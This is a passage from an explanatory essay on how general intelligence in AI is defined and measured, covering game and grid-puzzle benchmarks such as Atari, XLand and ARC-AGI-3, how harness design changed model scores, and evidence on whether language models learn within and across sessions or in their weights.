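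These measures cover less than Chollet's. A person who quickly learns to juggle gains a skill but creates no new explanation, so only Chollet's formula would count this learning. The explanatory creation rate also gives no credit for pure mathematics, such as Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, because a claim counts only if it changes what we expect to happen when we intervene in the world. Someone would also have to judge how severe each test was, which may be as hard as estimating a model's prior knowledge.

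Thomas defines an AGI as an artificial system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge, limited only by the laws of physics. Any two such systems could in principle arrive at the same knowledge, though one might take far longer. Such an AGI could therefore learn much more slowly than people do, which ARC Prize's definition does not allow.

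## Benchmarks made of unfamiliar environments

Before Chollet's paper, AI researchers who wanted to test agents in "a wide range of environments" usually turned to games. A game has rules, a goal and a score, and a computer can run it thousands of times. Their test suites differ in how much an agent or its developers could know about each game beforehand.

### Atari and unseen video games

The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and three colleagues described in 2013, connects a program to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. One of the colleagues, Joel Veness, had worked with Legg on AIQ. The program observes the screen and moves a simulated joystick, and its reward is usually the points it scores. Designers made these games to entertain people, so the games have more in common with ordinary human problems than AIQ's random programs do.

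Bellemare and his colleagues tuned their algorithms on five games and then tested them on 50 others. This prevented them from adjusting an algorithm to suit the test games, but the algorithm still had to learn each game through long practice. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN used the same algorithm and settings on 49 games, and on 29 of them it achieved more than 75% of a professional games tester's score. It trained a separate network on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of play, while the tester practised each game for about two hours. Because each game had its own network, the one trained on Breakout could not play Pong.

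In 2020 another DeepMind system, Agent57, beat the human standard on all 57 games in the usual set. It needed nearly 80 billion frames of play, which is more than 40 years at the console's normal speed. Atari therefore tests how wide a range of games a learning method can master, but not whether a single trained system can play many games or learn something new quickly.

In the early version, each game always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a program could score highly by finding a good sequence of joystick moves and repeating it. In 2018 Bellemare and other researchers recommended making the console repeat the previous move a quarter of the time, whatever the program chose, so that a memorised sequence would soon fail.

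The General Video Game AI Competition, which began in 2014, used games that the entrants had never seen. The organisers wrote small arcade games in a simple description language and ran each submitted program on ten secret ones. In the main contest, a program had 40 milliseconds to choose each move, but it did not need to learn the rules because it could use a simulator of the game to find out what would happen if it went left or fired. This contest tested whether one planning method worked in many new games. A later contest tested learning by removing the simulator and letting programs practise briefly on some levels before testing them on others.

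### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

Writing games by hand is slow, so in 2021 DeepMind built XLand, a system that generates the landscape, objects and goals of three-dimensional games. A goal might be to stand near a purple ball, or to see an opponent without being seen, as in hide and seek. DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, then tested them on games they had not trained on. The agents made at least some progress on nearly all of these, often by moving objects around until something worked.

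This repertoire is much broader than an Atari specialist's. But the agents received a description of each goal, and XLand's physics stayed the same, so the test mainly showed how well they could apply familiar behaviour to new combinations of familiar things.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) had to learn more during the test. Each task in a new version of XLand had rules about what happened when objects touched, some of them hidden. A yellow ball and a black cube might turn into a purple pyramid, or both might disappear. The agent played the same task several times with its weights fixed, but it could remember earlier attempts. If touching the ball to the cube had ruined the first attempt, it could keep them apart in the second. Over a few minutes of play, the agent improved about as quickly as people did on tasks that DeepMind's researchers had written by hand and kept out of training.

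The Adaptive Agent's improvement from one attempt to the next is direct evidence of in-context learning. However, DeepMind had trained it on an enormous number of tasks with hidden rules of the same general kind. This training prepared it well for learning in XLand, and the test did not measure how it would learn elsewhere.

### A grid puzzle

Chollet's first ARC-AGI test, published in 2019, uses puzzles instead of games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, followed by another input grid. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to infer the rule and draw the missing output grid exactly.

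In one published puzzle, the input grids have green lines on a black background. In the output grids, every black area that the lines completely enclose turns yellow. Some green shapes have a gap and their insides stay black, which rules out the simpler guess that yellow marks the inside of every green shape. The solver has to apply the rule to a grid with a different arrangement of lines. The puzzle requires only the idea of inside and outside, with no words or facts.

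A machine that had trained on ten thousand examples of this puzzle would easily fill in the enclosed areas. ARC-AGI provides only a handful of examples for each puzzle, and the next puzzle has a different rule. Chollet and colleagues wanted every puzzle to be one nobody could have practised, and they keep the puzzles used for official scores private, so they expected both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, to resist memorisation. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%.

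### How the scores on the puzzles rose

Machines did much worse for several years. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the launch paper for the third version, 913 teams entered the first public competition in 2020, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles. The winning program tried a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Training larger language models on more text helped surprisingly little.

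Two methods changed this in 2024. One was *test-time training*, in which a program adjusts a model's weights on the examples in each puzzle before answering. It raised the winning score in that year's competition to 53.5%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, reports a score of 55.5% for another team, MindsAI. The other method was training models to reason at length before they answer. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when it used far more computing power.

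ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires solvers to reason in several steps or apply several rules at once. People spend about five minutes on each puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The best competition entry that year scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Poetiq's harness, which repeatedly checked and revised the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had reached 54% for about $30 per puzzle.

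A year later, competition entrants had largely solved this version too. In the results released on December 4, 2026, four teams scored more than 85% on the private puzzles, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Entries had to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard in 12 hours on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of an open-source language model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent then inspected and revised the answers.

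Some much simpler systems have also solved a share of the puzzles, with very different amounts of preparation. CompressARC starts with random weights and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It solves 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. Case and Danger built AlexNot without any neural network (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). It searches for short programs and gets much of its ability from its designers, who wrote its detectors for basic patterns by hand. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of computing each. By contrast, the 2025 winner, NVARC, practised on large numbers of artificial puzzles and also trained on each test puzzle's examples.

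Artificial practice puzzles exposed a weakness in the original plan. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, a secret puzzle may closely resemble one the model has practised, even if nobody leaked it. Chollet and colleagues believe something like this happened with both versions of the benchmark, partly because Gemini used the puzzles' colour code without being told it. The rise in scores therefore probably reflects both better reasoning and better preparation.

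### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a square. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The grid contains no words, numbers or pictures of familiar objects such as door keys, and colours don't have their conventional meanings, such as green for "go".

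Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The official prompt contains only "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions for giving an answer. A player might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, and notice that the level ends when the block reaches a certain corner. The first level is easy enough to teach the basic idea. Later levels combine it with other rules, so a player who has forgotten what happened earlier will struggle.

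The designers gave the private games a wider range of rules than the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less. To check that two games were different, they tested whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably shared too much. They also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for some introductory ones.

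The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 *semi-private* games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the competition. The public games contain 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize leaves scores on the public games off its official leaderboard because those games are easier and developers can prepare for them. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying people's moves.

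### Scoring a level

The score for a level compares the number of actions a machine takes with a human baseline. The formula divides the baseline by the machine's count and squares the result:

Level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions. A machine that also takes 20 actions scores 100%, one that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 64%, and one that takes 40 actions scores 25%. Without the squaring, a machine that took twice as many actions as people would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous. On the official leaderboard, a run ends when the machine has used five times the human number of actions, at which point completing the level would score only 4%.

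A machine that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but the ratio is capped at 1.15. Without the cap, a machine that found a two-action trick in this level would have a ratio of 10, which could distort the average. The launch paper's text gives the maximum score as 115%, but its formula squares the capped ratio, which gives about 132%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last, for a total of 21. A machine that completes three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29%. If it took twice as many actions on those levels, it would score only about 7%. A machine's score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completes, so playing the early levels very well can't make up for failing the last one.

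Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for an hour or run a thousand calculations between moves without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience a player needs to work out and win an unfamiliar game. Like Chollet's formula, it does not account for how much computation the player uses.

### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public, without selecting them for any special skill, to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Each received $115–$140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. They made 2,893 attempts at 414 games, and a typical successful attempt took about eight minutes. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt.

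The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solved them all. The baseline is also stricter than it sounds, because it is the median of only the people who completed the level. If four of the ten completed it, the baseline comes from the third best of those four, and the other six have no effect. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2026) nevertheless wrote, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%."

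OpenAI later used ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average human tester would have scored 48%. A machine could therefore score well below 100% and still play better than most of the human testers.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

Leading models at first scored below 1% on the semi-private games. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the later models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

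The low score puzzled OpenAI because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the problem to the official harness, which deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, including what Sol had seen in the early levels.

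OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. It kept the private reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of deleting old material, it used *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text. Neither setting gave Sol any information about the games.

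*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported much higher public scores in the same month with a more elaborate harness. Models wrote each game's rules as a program, compared its predictions with what happened, and used it to plan their moves. Claude models reached 99% and Sol reached 95%. These results are weaker evidence of general ability because the games were public. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues also reran it with a different model or setting and kept the better result.

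In September, GPT-6 Astra made the largest jump on the semi-private games. ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The *provider adapter* uses features from the model's developer, in this case the two settings OpenAI had recommended in July.

| Date | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
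| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | Public | 38.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. Leading models generally played about as efficiently as people once they had learned how a game worked. These results surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to need more exploration than people even when they won.

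Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for object positions, the effects of the controls and its planned moves. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", recorded a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats that test as a measure of the model and its tools together, because the human players had no computer to program.

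Astra used actions efficiently, but it was expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus for each game they finished.

Newer models have improved on Astra's standard score. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. A team from Tufa Labs won the offline competition with 72.56%. Frieder's agents scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard by testing guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and saving the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files.

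### What the harness gap shows

After Astra's release, a comparison between its 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% spread widely. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. It also noted that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best score in the standard harness.

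TNW is right about the comparison, but its headline overstates the point. Sol had the same two features in July and scored only 38.3%, on easier games than Astra faced. The harness cannot explain that difference, so most of it must come from the model. The adapter allowed Astra to use an ability it already had.

A harness can also supply some of the reasoning a model would otherwise have to do. In an example from the launch paper, researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. This suggests that the harness contained a strategy that suited some games and not others. OpenAI's adapter is much less open to this objection because it preserves and compresses a model's memory, which would be just as useful for writing a report.

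ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's model the same way, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. The first reason is a good one for comparing models. The second is more debatable, because the human testers could remember their thoughts between moves without writing them down. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each turn would probably score badly too. The adapter therefore makes the test more like the one people took, while the standard harness also tests how well a model decides what to write down. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

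Neither score measures continual learning. Both harnesses help a model remember what it has discovered during one game, but they don't test whether that experience would make it play better a month later. Whether learning within a session is enough for general intelligence is a separate dispute.

### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra came close to that score. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can learn, so 55 games are a very small sample. The games are also very similar, since they all take place on a small grid with a few controls, the same action always has the same effect in the same situation, and each level has a definite end. A new employee may instead have to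 decide what the goal should be, deal with people who change their minds, and wait months to find out whether a decision was right.

Another reason for caution is that developers could train models on large numbers of artificial games resembling ARC-AGI-3, as they could with the grid puzzles. The launch paper warned of this, but outsiders can't check whether it happened with the models that later did well. Such practice is less useful for the private games because their rules are different, but a model could still learn general habits, such as trying every control once and looking for whatever ends the level. People also bring these habits to new games, so it is hard to say how much of this practice would be unfair.

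ARC Prize is open about making a new test after every success, and describes the gap between AI and humans as a moving target. Some people will see this as moving the goalposts. Chollet's rule concerns tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, so a solved test only shows that the designers need to look for another such task. AGI becomes more plausible as these tasks get harder to find.

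ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will address the "invention gap" by setting tasks that require new ideas, and Case and Danger give its theme as open-ended innovation. This could be a significant change from the earlier tests, because most people can work out a small game in ten minutes but few can invent something new on demand. If ordinary people also find the tasks hard, a machine's failure would show that it falls short of inventive people, and Chollet's rule would not count that failure as evidence against AGI.

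## Whether current AI systems learn or mostly recall

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which it could not have done simply by reciting its training text. But its weights did not change during the games. Whether this counts as learning depends partly on where we look for it. A language model can store new information in its weights during training, in its *context* (the text in its input) during a session, and in notes or files that its harness keeps between sessions.

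### Three places where a model can learn

Suppose Nadia starts work in the accounts office of a firm that hires out building tools, and the firm gives a language model the same job. Both have to learn the firm's procedures, such as getting a second person to approve any refund above £200 and never sending a reminder to one old customer who always pays late.

Nadia has taken a bookkeeping course, and training has probably put more about bookkeeping into the model's weights than she will ever read. Neither the course nor the training covered the £200 rule. To put the rule into the weights, someone would have to train the model again on examples of it. Every copy of the model could then apply the rule in every session without looking it up. But the extra training might damage the model's other abilities, and someone has to organise it, whereas Nadia's brain changes on its own throughout the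 day.

On her first morning, Nadia reads the office manual and a colleague corrects her twice. The model can take in the same manual and corrections through its context, and will probably follow them straight away. Nadia still remembers most of this the next day, but the model loses all of it when the session ends.

The harness can reduce the loss by saving a file of procedures for the model to read each morning, much like Nadia's notebook. But Nadia also remembers much that she never wrote down. After six months she may notice that an invoice looks wrong before she can explain why. The model keeps only what it or someone else put into words, and the file takes up room in its context every time the model reads it.

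| Place | What the model gains | What it loses when the session ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Knowledge and skills for every session | Nothing, though later training may damage them |
| Context | Immediate use of new instructions, examples and corrections | Everything |
| Notes | Facts and procedures for later sessions | Whatever nobody wrote down |

A definition based on repertoire can treat all three places alike, because the £200 rule adds to what the model can do, even if only until the evening. Legg and Hutter's formula separates training from the other two. Training determines the model's policy, so what it learned there counts as something the agent knew at the start. Context and notes are part of what the agent has seen so far, and using them well raises its score. Chollet's measure gives the model credit for a new skill it picks up from a page of instructions, but counts earlier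 training against it. Byrnes wants lasting changes that build on one another, so learning that disappears every evening would not satisfy him, and his linear algebra example suggests that notes might not either.

Notes also raise the question of who or what has learned. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which describes a test of AI agents on office work, answers with a formula that covers the model and its harness together:

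(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, *s* for whatever the harness retains, *e* for new experience, and *U* for the procedure that turns experience into changes. Continual learning can change θ, *s* or both. When the firm's model saves the £200 rule to a file, only *s* changes. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes a shift in the field from looking for a system's abilities almost entirely in its weights to finding them spread over weights, memory files, written skills and the rules that connect these. As a result, the firm could replace the model with a competitor's and keep most of what the old one had "learned" about the office.

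### The case that models mostly recall

Psychologists distinguish *crystallised intelligence*, the use of knowledge and skills already acquired, from *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about something new. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, an online essay, proposes that language models have strong crystallised intelligence but, for their level of skill, much weaker fluid intelligence than people. Its writer once thought that a human-level score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, would mean AGI. Models then did very well on the SAT while remaining mediocre at many other things.

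The writer describes a sliding scale of understanding, and does not think that models only repeat what they have seen. The scale runs from shallow rules of thumb that work only in familiar situations to a deep understanding of the world that can deal with any problem and invent new tools and concepts on the spot. Reversed riddles show what happens near the shallow end. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "he is my son", although the boy's father is elsewhere. The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. When the riddle was changed to state outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, older models often still answered "his mother", while newer ones usually notice the change.

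Uneven ability is another reason to suspect recall. Models have advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, where developers can produce endless practice problems and check the answers automatically. But an AI running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent. If models could reason through any new problem, we might expect their abilities to depend less on what they had practised. However, this unevenness is mainly evidence of what models can already do. It shows where their training was limited, but we can't tell from it how quickly a model would learn to run a shop.

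*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* points out that DeepMind's MuZero can play 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th. Like DQN, MuZero needed separate training for each game, whereas a person who had played 57 could probably play the next one right away.

The amount of training data language models need suggests that they learn inefficiently when training updates their weights. A leading model trains on something like ten trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 1,400 lifetimes of 80 years to read that many. Evolution may have given people a head start, but they still have to learn skills such as bookkeeping for themselves. The amount of training data is much weaker evidence about how well models learn from their context, where they can often follow a new rule after reading it once.

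A reader of the essay also sees signs of "brute-forcing" in GPT-5.5's work on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The model produced between 40,000 and 60,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning for each puzzle, about half the length of the first Harry Potter book. People took about five minutes over each puzzle, though the reader says they mostly solve them at a glance. Even so, the model's reasoning is very long. Chollet's formula would not count this against the model, because it does not include the amount of computing used.

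### The case that they learn

The essay also gives some evidence that models do more than recall. Models have become much better at chess, although the number of chess games in their training text has probably not changed much since 2023. They also do better when they have longer to think, whereas a system that only retrieved stored answers would stop improving after a few words.

The most direct evidence comes from tasks that require information that did not exist during training. Nobody could have trained a model on Nadia's office manual before the firm wrote it, or on the private games of ARC-AGI-3. When a model presses a key, sees what happens and uses the result ten moves later, it has learned something in any ordinary sense. Some games may require only the modest learning in Legg and Hutter's two casinos, but Astra also had to combine rules that changed from level to level.

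One commenter on the essay, who thinks "mostly crystallised" is about right, suggests that training also crystallises habits of exploration. That seems plausible, but people rely on such habits too, so the point weakens the contrast between learning and recall more than it supports the view that current systems mostly recall. The important question is how unfamiliar a situation can be before these habits stop working.

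Proofs of open problems rule out recall in the narrow sense of repeating what somebody has already written. For example, no such proof existed before OpenAI's internal model found its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. These proofs show much less clearly that the model learned quickly, because a mathematician who knows many techniques can sometimes solve a new problem by finding the right combination. A long proof does require some learning along the way, since each step relies on earlier steps that were unknown when the work began. But mathematics is also one of the subjects in which models have had the most practice. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that a large repertoire, together with long reasoning, can produce new knowledge, but weak evidence about how the same model would perform in its first month in an accounts office.

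The essay proposes tests that would better distinguish the two explanations. One is a chess variant in which usually good habits, such as controlling the centre of the board, are harmful. Another is to remove a piece of knowledge from a model and see whether the model can work it out again from first principles, which is similar to Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra. The writer concedes that people also fall into traps and need time to adjust, so a fair version of the chess test would compare how much people and models improve between the first game and the twentieth.

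### Patel's argument about learning on the job

A model loses what it has learned when a session ends, and for a business this may matter more than how clever the model was during the session. Patel argued this in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), after spending more than a hundred hours building tools to help produce his show. He had asked models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help him write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short, language-only tasks that should suit a language model.

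The results didn't get better, which bothered him. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things, such as what his audience liked, and thinking about how to improve. Within a session, a model might write four bad paragraphs, see how he had rewritten them, and then start making good suggestions, but by the next session it would have lost its sense of his style. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less because of their raw intelligence.

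Patel compared writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by passing notes from one student to the next. When a student makes her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thought no set of notes would be good enough, and that summaries of past sessions have the same weakness. He found that Anthropic's Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement he had made with it because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

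The comparison works for skills that are hard to put into words, but less well for Nadia's office, where much of what she needs to know is already in a manual. In the comparison, every student is also a beginner, while a language model is more like a student who has already learned most other instruments.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He expected very rapid change after that, because copies of a model could pool what they learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world.

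Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this but denied that people learn in a fundamentally different way from models. He thought people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but these are differences of degree and were shrinking. He thought that some simple extra training would probably fix Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had turned this into an easy product because other weaknesses limited models more. In mid-2025, for example, they could not match a programmer who had three hours for a job.

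Later developments partly support Greenblatt. By September 2026, Astra could often do much longer jobs alone, though its weights still did not change between jobs. Better training and longer sessions had helped a good deal without solving Patel's problem. Reliability remained a weakness, and learning on the job is one of the main ways people become reliable.

Greenblatt also estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. If a model could learn as much from each experience as the best people do, with a similar amount of computing, the available computers would already be enough to make it vastly superhuman. He therefore expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning on the job.

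A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, had a median date of 2028 for the kind of learning that Patel expected in 2032. In the scenario, developers get there gradually by retraining their models on new data from real work every week, and later every day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he has worked out how to make an AI do something, "that's it, it's done". Then the user does the learning and saves the result as a prompt or a program. This works well for a task that stays the same, but poorly for one like editing Patel's show, where the standard keeps rising.

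### Testing improvement over a series of tasks

A high score can't settle whether an agent has learned from its work, since a model that learns nothing may simply be good at the job. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running every system twice. In one run it works through a series of related problems and keeps its experience. In the other it meets each problem fresh. They measure the difference as a share of the room for improvement:

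Normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15/60, or 25%.

In one of the six series, the system must answer 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure labels. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system may make up to 15 queries per question and scores more for using fewer, so remembering what the labels mean helps. Halfway through, the database is reorganised, and part of what the system knew becomes wrong. In another series, the system receives 90 radio scans and must keep a list of transmitters, including those that have gone silent for a while.

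| Method | Model | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history kept in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 (automatic memory) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history kept in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE (a running playbook) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
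| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

All these systems did better with experience than without it, so they were learning in the sense that matters here, but the gains were uneven. The best system improved clearly at forecasting sales and tracking transmitters, but hardly at all at poker, working in an unfamiliar codebase or comparing medical studies. The systems often reached a wrong conclusion early and kept it despite being told that their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than systems built to manage memory. It did work better than the notepads and ACE, but Mem0 did just as well as the full history with the same model. A gain of 25% also can't be read as a quarter of what a perfect learner would achieve, because for many of these tasks nobody knows how well such a learner would do.

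In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on series of 100 tasks in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise a *skill*, a file of instructions for later use. Working in sequence helped in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject. The largest improvement was for GPT-5.3-Codex in healthcare, where its average score rose from 0.38 to 0.61. Its average score in office work rose by less than 0.01.

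Some of this learning may be shallow. The same model's score rose from 0.32 to 0.86 on healthcare questions that required an exact answer, but only from 0.40 to 0.52 on open-ended ones. It may have learned a good deal about the expected answer format, as well as some medicine. Agents that kept their history and feedback but wrote no skill files had almost the same average results as those that wrote them, though written skills did help with repeatable procedures and strict formats. The weakest model, GPT-4o, wrote the most skills and reused them least.

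*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) comes closest to Nadia's situation. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one job, a chip engineer compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks their security and writes a notice for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and assignments it never reaches count as failures. To pass an assignment, it must satisfy every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average.

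The best of 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 42.2% of the levels with one attempt at each. With feedback and a second attempt, it passed 47.7% and completed 28 of the 120 jobs. It passed the first level in 86% of jobs and the fifth in 23%. This drop isn't evidence that it failed to build on experience, because one failure ends a job, so even a system that never got worse would show a steep fall. Of the jobs in which Opus 5 reached a given level, it passed that level in 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%, from first to fifth. These rates don't decline steadily, although the later levels have longer checklists. They don't demonstrate learning either, since the jobs in which it reached the later levels were probably the easier ones.

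The exam also lacks the comparison that makes *Continual Learning Bench* informative. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring how much the retained knowledge contributed would require a matching run with the harness's memory wiped before every job. For now, its scores are better evidence of how well agents do long professional work than of how much they learn from it. The scores also show how much the harness matters, since one harness averaged 28% and another 17% on the same six models.

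### Writing new knowledge into the weights

All of these agents had fixed weights. Training the weights after release, as Greenblatt and *AI 2027* envisage, would avoid the limits of notes, but it can cause *catastrophic forgetting*. Because the same weights support many abilities, teaching a network something new can damage what it learned before. Researchers described the problem in 1989. It also affects commercial development, because companies train a model in several rounds before and after its release. *Continual Learning in Transition* cites experiments in which knowledge of particular subjects, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as later training continued. Among models with between one and seven billion weights, the decline was greater in the larger ones.

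O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested the simplest case they could. They invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained a small model on twenty of them, one after another. They then asked the model questions it had not seen. Some required only recalling a fact, while others required applying it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

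After training on the twentieth fact, the model answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly when the training for each fact had repeated the same statement in two formats. It answered 46% correctly when the training for each fact had used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. With the relevant fact in its prompt, the original model answered 91% correctly, though under more lenient marking. In this experiment, reading a fact in context worked far better than having learned it in the weights a few facts earlier.

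The forgetting depended on how the researchers taught the *later* facts. After ten further facts, the model correctly answered between 44% and 48% of questions about the original fact if the later training was varied, and 8% or 9% if it was repetitive, regardless of how they had taught the original one. Forgotten facts were not entirely lost. Where repetitive training had left the model unable to answer any question about a fact, it typically still kept 69% of the increase in the probability it gave to the statement itself. Similarly, people sometimes cannot recall a name but recognise it at once. The models were small, with four or eight billion weights, and single facts are much simpler than a way of working, so the exact figures may not carry over to the leading systems.

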